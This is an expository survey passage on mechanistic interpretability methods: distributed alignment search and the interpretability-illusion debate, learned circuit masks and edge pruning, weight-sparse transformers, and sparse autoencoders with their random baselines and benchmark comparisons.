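The diagonal patch works as well as the real one. The two runs differ by 4 along h₁, and a patch along the diagonal changes h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The change in h₂ activates the dormant unit and changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway the network never uses by itself.

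They expected the same thing in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. In the hand-written circuit, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the repeated name's position to the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but plays almost no part. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it, that would make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed.

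| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of 100 per cent eliminates the right name's lead. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three Name Mover heads cannot read when computing their attention. Removing the disconnected part takes away most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP even slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name.

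Makelov and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two signals about position that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. This is partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that swapped one remembered fact for another, such as Rome for Paris as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Removing the disconnected part of these directions also eliminated their effect. Such patches are closely related to a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights, which may explain why those edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

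### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations vary in many directions as the inputs change, and these can include directions that later layers ignore, so a perfectly good explanation can have a disconnected part. As an example, they apply the removal test to h₃ in the three-unit network. Patching along the part that remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so h₃ fails the test even though it is the one direction that everybody accepts.

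That calculation uses the remaining vector at its reduced length, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The diagonal also passes, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues had called the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden units lets the diagonal take over the role of h₃. They think the distinction is meaningful in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

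Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the experiments. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Their study of Alpaca had reached about 85 per cent even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They also point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so three effects of this size together would flip the answer. In their experiments on facts, they had trained and tested each direction on the same single pair, so it might not work for any other fact.

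The two groups agree about where the position signal is but disagree about what a successful patch proves. In the replication by Wu and colleagues, one direction had an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP. The MLP patch shows that a change along this direction can shift the answer a little, but not that the model normally uses the direction to carry the position. The other results in the table suggest that it doesn't.

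The replication also confirmed that heads 8.6 and 8.10 matter most in layer 8, but a direction found in these two heads together had an IIA below 20 per cent. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the hand-written circuit includes.

### Restricting the map

Testing on new inputs exposes some of these problems. Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on new prompts with familiar names, but IIA was low when they tested their maps on names absent from training. However, the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues studied still had its effect on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so testing on new inputs does not detect a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

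Random baselines showed a reason for caution in both cases. The most flexible maps did at least as well on random Pythia models as on trained ones, and Makelov and colleagues found their stronger direction in an MLP with random weights. The baseline has to match the size of the model, though, because a wider layer offers more random directions to search. Geiger and colleagues found that rotations could not beat chance on small random networks, but began to when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input.

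Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup table. A rotation cannot send the code (5, 3) to an arbitrary point, because the results for inputs 3 and 5 already determine where it goes. The justification for this restriction is less clear. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of rotations rose along with the model's own accuracy, as expected if they were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot formalize it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the rotations may have learned part of the task.

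*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do this. This is weak support for using only linear maps, since most of the searches used linear maps themselves. A better argument for them is that attention heads and MLP neurons begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a linear map finds roughly what the next component can read in one step. However, linear maps cannot rule out a variable that the model decodes over several layers.

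Recent theoretical work clarifies the choice but doesn't settle it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network agree under every matching pair of interventions, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A one-to-one re-encoding of the network preserves the agreement, so agreement alone cannot favour one encoding over another. To locate a variable, a researcher must also assign it a separate block of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, which makes partly correct explanations hard to judge, and suggests measuring distances between computations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the statistics of testing causal claims. Better statistics make an IIA score more reliable, but they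 don't show whether the answer came from the map rather than the network.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all later layers must read from, and then checking the result by other means. Without using distributed alignment search, they calculated which direction in the stream most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity to the direction learned by distributed alignment search was 0.78, where identical directions would score 1 and random ones about 0.03. They also confirmed that the S-Inhibition heads write to the learned direction. These checks were possible only because someone had already worked out the circuit by hand.

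Researchers still use the method, and some still take a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) does. The method can also give a clear negative result. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in two versions of a model that does arithmetic. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. Training a rotation was therefore not enough to produce a carry variable that worked on new problems, though the models may still represent the carry at another place or in a non-linear form.

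## Learned masks that select part of a model

Learning a mask requires only a behaviour to preserve, whereas distributed alignment search needs someone to propose an algorithm first. The researcher puts a gate on every weight, attention head or connection in a model, and gradient descent closes as many gates as it can without disrupting the behaviour. The parts whose gates stay open are the proposed circuit. Training doesn't change the model's own weights, so a mask can only remove parts of the model. This makes it sound safer than a probe, which adds weights.

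### Training the gates

Let zᵢ be the gate on part i, where 1 leaves the part intact and 0 removes it. Training minimises

average of D(x, z) over inputs x + λ Σᵢ P(zᵢ > 0),

where D measures how badly the masked model performs on input x and λ is the price of an open gate. If λ is 0.01 and closing a gate would raise D by 0.02, the gate should stay open. If closing it would raise D by only 0.001, it should close. D can compare the masked model's answers either with the correct labels or with the full model's answers.

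Gradient descent works by small changes, and a gate that must be 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. A common solution comes from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017). Each gate gets one trainable number, θ. At every training step, the computer draws a random u between 0 and 1 and calculates

s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β) and z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)),

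where β is a constant and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly and cuts off the ends, so z is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the gate is fully closed 17 per cent of the time, fully open 17 per cent of the time and partly open otherwise. At θ = 3, it is closed 1 per cent of the time and fully open 80 per cent. For a given u, z rises smoothly with θ between the two extremes, which gives the loss a slope that gradient descent can follow. The penalty has a slope too, because P(z > 0) equals sigmoid(θ + β log 11). At the end, the researcher rounds each gate to 0 or 1.

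Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used such masks in place of probes. They froze BERT, added a linear classifier on top, and trained the classifier and the gates together to label words or parse sentences. With one gate for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, the mask takes only 72 bits to write down, and it still did well on part-of-speech tagging and parsing. An MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits. But the 72 bits exclude the linear classifier, which has thousands of weights.

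### Edge pruning and greedy search

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the gates on connections between parts. Each prompt has a corrupted twin with a different answer, for example one with other names. If y_j is the output of part j on the original prompt and ỹ_j its output on the twin, part i receives

Σ_j [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j],

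so closing a gate amounts to patching that connection. For D they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's.

The main alternative is greedy search. ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and removes it if the result changes by less than a threshold. If two connections carry the same information, whichever one ACDC tests first will seem unnecessary, because the other still supplies that information, and the second will then seem essential. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran ACDC, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer, and the circuits varied substantially. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches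 at once, but it also scores each connection separately.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, using 200 prompts and removing 96.6 per cent of the connections:

| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

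Choosing between the two names at random would score about 0.69, and only edge pruning did better. Edge pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. On CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model, it kept 1,041 of 3.9 million connections for the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and False". The resulting circuit was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the full model.

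### Choosing is also fitting

There are about 2⁸⁰³ ways to keep 100 connections out of 10,000, so the choice carries about 800 bits. If each mask's answers to yes-or-no questions were independent coin flips, one mask in 2⁷⁰⁰ would match any given list of 700 labels, and about 2¹⁰³ masks would match it in total. Real masks have less capacity than this, because most of them break the network and similar masks give similar answers. Still, the fact that a mask only removes connections doesn't guarantee that the result was in the network before. By the same calculation, the CodeLlama mask carries about 13,800 bits, and Bhaskar and colleagues trained it on 3,840 true-or-false problems.

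They tested on held-out problems, which earlier work on circuit discovery had not done. But a mask, like a probe, could pass such a test by building a general rule from parts the model uses for something else.

The clearest evidence that learning a mask can itself train a network comes from networks with untrained weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights, trained only a mask, and concluded that "masking is training". The masked networks recognised 95.3 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 97.7 per cent for a network with trained weights. On small colour photographs in ten classes, the best mask without further adjustments to the weights reached about 66 per cent, compared with 69 to 78 per cent for trained networks.

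Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues scaled this up to ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They kept 30 per cent of the random weights in a large classifier, Wide ResNet-50, and got 73.3 per cent accuracy, matching a trained ResNet-34 about the size of the part they kept. They explain this with a counting argument. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good, the chance that none of S subnetworks is good is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a billion and S is ten billion, that chance is about one in 20,000, and S grows extremely fast with the network's width. Two of their results on the small photographs fit this account. Masks worked best when they kept 30 to 70 per cent of the weights, near the point where the number of possible choices is largest, and widening the network helped even when the number of kept weights stayed the same.

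Transformers behave similarly. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found that a transformer with random weights contains subnetworks that can translate. With pretrained word vectors, these subnetworks reached 98 per cent of a small trained transformer's score on one dataset. But these masks are very large. The one on Wide ResNet-50 carries about 60 million bits, so we can infer little from it about a circuit of 100 connections.

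Cao and colleagues ran the random baseline on BERT itself. They either reset everything except the word vectors or reset those as well.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Only word vectors kept | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | MLP probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| | MLP probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
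| | MLP probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The paper concludes that masks score higher than MLP probes on trained models and lower on random ones. The result for trained models holds on all three tasks. The result for random models clearly holds only for names with everything reset, and for parts of speech the mask beat the probe on both random models. A fairer point in the mask's favour is that it had a wider gap between trained and random BERT in every comparison. The weights it kept also clustered in particular layers of trained BERT, earliest for parts of speech, but spread evenly in the version with a random encoder.

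### A benchmark for finding circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), sets up a common test for methods that locate circuits. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four language models. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them. Each circuit gets a faithfulness score, f, based on logit differences, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. One summary score, CPR, is the area under f across sizes, so circuits that outperform the full model raise it. The other, CMD, is the area between f and 1, so 0 is best and f above 1 counts as an error.

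The benchmark also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit. For this model, the score is the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (CMD) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
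| Attribution patching, several gradient steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Attribution and mask methods performed best, and the version of attribution patching in the table was the best on average. The mask method was competitive but needed too much memory for the two larger models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition gained most by combining methods and by filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

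These scores measure whether a small set of connections can keep the right answer ahead of the wrong one under one kind of ablation. They do not measure whether the connections work together as they do in the full model, or whether anyone can understand them. For example, patching every connection gave the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice at recovering the known circuit. However, Mueller and colleagues ran that method on fewer examples because it is slow.

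### Models trained to have small circuits

Even an accurate mask on an ordinary model usually keeps too much of the model to read. To address this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000 nonzero. The researchers then learned a mask for each of 20 simple tasks, replacing every removed node (a neuron, or one channel of an attention head or the residual stream) with its average activation. The masked model had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

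At equal performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary one. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

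Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough for two. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. The full, unmasked model failed on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is much better evidence for the explanation than a low loss, because these inputs were not used to choose the mask.

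Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations, and used it to change the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark, but they call this preliminary. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits an ordinary model's weights into sparse factors instead of training a sparse model.

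### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

A replication from February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The replication also found that a mask small enough to read can create a behaviour. The test task was one no sensible model would perform, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A mask of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

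Some nodes also changed their role. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the masked one. Another circuit still performed the task even though the mask had removed the attention pattern that the full model uses to find the name.

The most informative test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". In the training prompts the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose either the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The full model was right on 81 per cent of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on reversing the second name's gender. Of 100 masks trained from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these selected circuits that gave the wrong pronoun for almost all same-gender prompts.

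The trouble arises partly because the masks were trained on correct answers rather than the model's own. Training a mask to match the model's output, as edge pruning does, would remove the incentive to fit the nonsense task. It would not have separated the two pronoun rules, which agree on every training prompt. The replication also set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI used averages. Its author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The author blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. One commenter suggested ablating random or deliberately awkward subsets of the unwanted nodes, so that a mask can't depend on removing parts that happen to cancel out.

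### Parts without an algorithm

A mask lists the parts of a circuit but doesn't explain what they do. Researchers at OpenAI chose three circuits that looked simple and took about a day to explain each one. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region of their 1,041-connection circuit and formed a conjecture about it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that finding circuits is increasingly automatic, while explaining them still largely requires human analysis.

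The list can also hide that there is more than one thing to explain. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods return a single circuit per task, even if the model handles some examples differently from others. And a mask that recovered all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit would not show whether the S-Inhibition heads pass on John's name or his position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that out by writing prompts that varied the name and the position separately.

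## Sparse autoencoders: dictionaries trained to rebuild activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on a large supply of a model's activations and learns to rebuild each one from a few directions in a dictionary. Unlike probes, alignment maps and masks, it does not need anyone to choose a label, algorithm or behaviour to look for in advance. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for one property of the text and that, if superposition is real, the dictionary will separate the overlapping features.

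An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of numbers that are zero or positive, one for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction. Researchers call an entry of z, together with its direction, a latent. The separate word is useful because a latent is something the SAE has learned, and it may or may not match a feature of the model. Training minimises the average of

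‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the magnitudes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec must have length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every zᵢ and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making z sparser.

Other designs control activity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

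### What the trainer decides

People don't specify which features an SAE should find, but they do choose its size, its sparsity, its training data and the random seed that sets its starting weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for one of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. An SAE of that size has about 340 million weights. The paper let between 80 and 320 latents be active at a time.

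No dictionary size is obviously right. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that several narrower latents in a larger dictionary may replace one latent in a smaller one, and that a second SAE trained on the first can break its latents into parts.

The sparsity penalty can also distort what a latent means. Suppose a model represents words that start with S along a direction s and the word "snake" along a perpendicular direction k, so that the activation at "snake" is s + k. An accurate dictionary would use two latents, each with the value 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. But training can tilt the "snake" latent until it points halfway between s and k. With a value of √2, this latent rebuilds s + k by itself, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent must then stay at zero on "snake", and the encoder can do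 this by subtracting the "snake" signal from it.

The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "starts with S" latent now responds to words that start with S except "snake" and any others that have their own latents. David Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption in 2024. Paulo and Belrose give the example of "starts with L" and "lion". Someone looking only at the "starts with S" latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "snake", because the SAE has moved that information into the "snake" latent.

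The random seed should not matter if SAEs find the features a model really has. To test this, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that overall similarity was as high as possible, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

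The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents by this test. The figure was 30 per cent for a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

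Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The original design, which penalises activity, was more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement. The instability therefore varies between SAEs, and it is worse with the larger dictionaries and TopK designs that researchers have been moving towards. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up the space of activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

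### Labels and their scores

Nobody can read tens of thousands of latents by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels and another checks them. Korznikov and colleagues did it this way:

1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Show a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and ask it which ones do.
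4. Score the label by the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 0.5.

A high score means that the label predicts when the latent is active, but it doesn't show that the model uses the latent. Individual labels can also be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a latent that picked out Italian places almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but whose automatic label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

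Averaging the scores causes another problem, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). An SAE for Gemma-2-2B could have 2,304 latents that each copy one number from the activation, and another 71,424 that each respond to one particular pair of words. About 97 per cent of the latents would then have perfect labels, but the reconstruction would come entirely from the unreadable 3 per cent. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

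### Readable latents from a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what label scores look like when the model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model came in five versions:

- the normal trained model;
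- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a similar copy that kept the trained vectors for tokens;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control that used the trained weights but gave a token a new random vector every time it occurred.

In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained and random versions' scores differed more. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction.

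A random network can produce readable latents because the text it receives already has structure. The word "lion" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random weights scramble that vector without erasing it. A probe can detect sentiment in an untrained BERT for the same reason. Suppose an activation is h = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and only a few entries of z are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z, which has the same few active entries but new directions. An SAE can then learn a latent for "lion", and the label "the word 'lion'" will predict its activations almost perfectly. The control doesn't produce such a latent because "lion" has no consistent vector there. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

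The latents in trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens they responded to. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Label scores don't measure this difference, and a latent for a single word is about the easiest kind to label.

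Some earlier comparisons favoured trained models over random ones. Label scores distinguished the two in one-layer transformers, and SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may find learned features in trained models, but they object to using a high average label score as evidence of this.

### Known features and frozen dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then gave four SAE designs the right number of latents and the right sparsity, and counted how many directions each one found.

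When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs (the last trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9 per cent, so the activations did contain the information needed to recover them.

The second version of the test was more like real text, where some properties are common and others very rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features, and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is right. Unlike real features, though, the artificial ones occurred independently of each other, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many features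 an SAE finds in a language model.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a different kind of random baseline. The model was fully trained, but part of the SAE was not. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder's weights. A third let the directions move, but only as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time:

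| Test | Full training | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probe on the best single latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probe on the best five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Label scores were also close, at 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for full training. The editing test swaps some latents between two cities, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

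None of Korznikov and colleagues' three baselines matches full training on every test, so their claim that the baselines match it is too strong. Their headline figures for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different baselines. Across all the models and layers they tried, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

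The baseline that did best on editing is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any other direction that training moves it towards. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the baseline still has plenty of room to learn. With the directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to 0.55, compared with the 0.5 or so that an edit that changed nothing would get for leaving the other facts alone.

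The probing result is harder to dismiss. Completely fixed random directions scored 0.69, almost as much as full training, probably because some of 73,728 latents will track almost any topic by chance. The reconstruction result shows how much an SAE can achieve by selecting directions. A random set of 160 directions would capture about 7 per cent of an activation's squared length on average. With fixed random directions, the SAE still explained 43 per cent of the variance, because the trained encoder could pick a suitable set for each activation. As with masks, choosing from a large enough collection is a way of fitting. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method, and the evidence supports no more than that.

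### Against simpler methods

If latents correspond to the concepts a model works with, they should help with practical tasks. Part of the MIB benchmark tests whether latents help to locate the variables of a proposed algorithm. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which latents to swap between two runs, and a similar mask to choose among the plain dimensions of the activation. They compared both with distributed alignment search, which learns new directions for each variable, and with swapping the whole activation. The table gives the average percentage of swaps in Gemma-2 that had the predicted effect:

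| Variable | Alignment search | Plain dimensions | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, simple multiple choice | 79 | 56 | 48 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, school science | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 63 | 64 | 48 |

Alignment search has the most freedom to fit the proposed algorithm, so its lead is not surprising. Comparing the two masks is fairer because both had the same guidance. In that comparison, the SAE latents were usually no better than plain dimensions.

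Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and identifying basketball players. One ordinary probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They expected the SAE probe to do better when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer accidental patterns to learn.

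SAE probes beat the best simpler method on only 2.2 per cent of the datasets. Someone who tried every method and kept whichever did best on validation data would choose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but having them as an option made no meaningful difference to the results.

One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label was accurate for the English text it came from, but it would have misled anyone who assumed the latent responded to the concept in any language.

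Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6 per cent of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information across the prompt too. They say in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted SAEs to win, but promising results disappeared each time they worked hard on a baseline.

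### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith and colleagues hoped SAEs would help detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the detector had never seen. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could fit it, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

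The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The AUC of these probes on unfamiliar data was about 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. This loss explains part of the failure. The cause of the rest is unclear, because even an ideal dictionary may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts.

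Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority. They suspected that the field had invested too much in the method, given how rarely it beat simple alternatives. They did not consider SAEs useless, though, and cited Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign because these seemed to reduce absorption.

The team later moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, towards work that researchers can test on concrete tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). According to the accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how useful a better score was.

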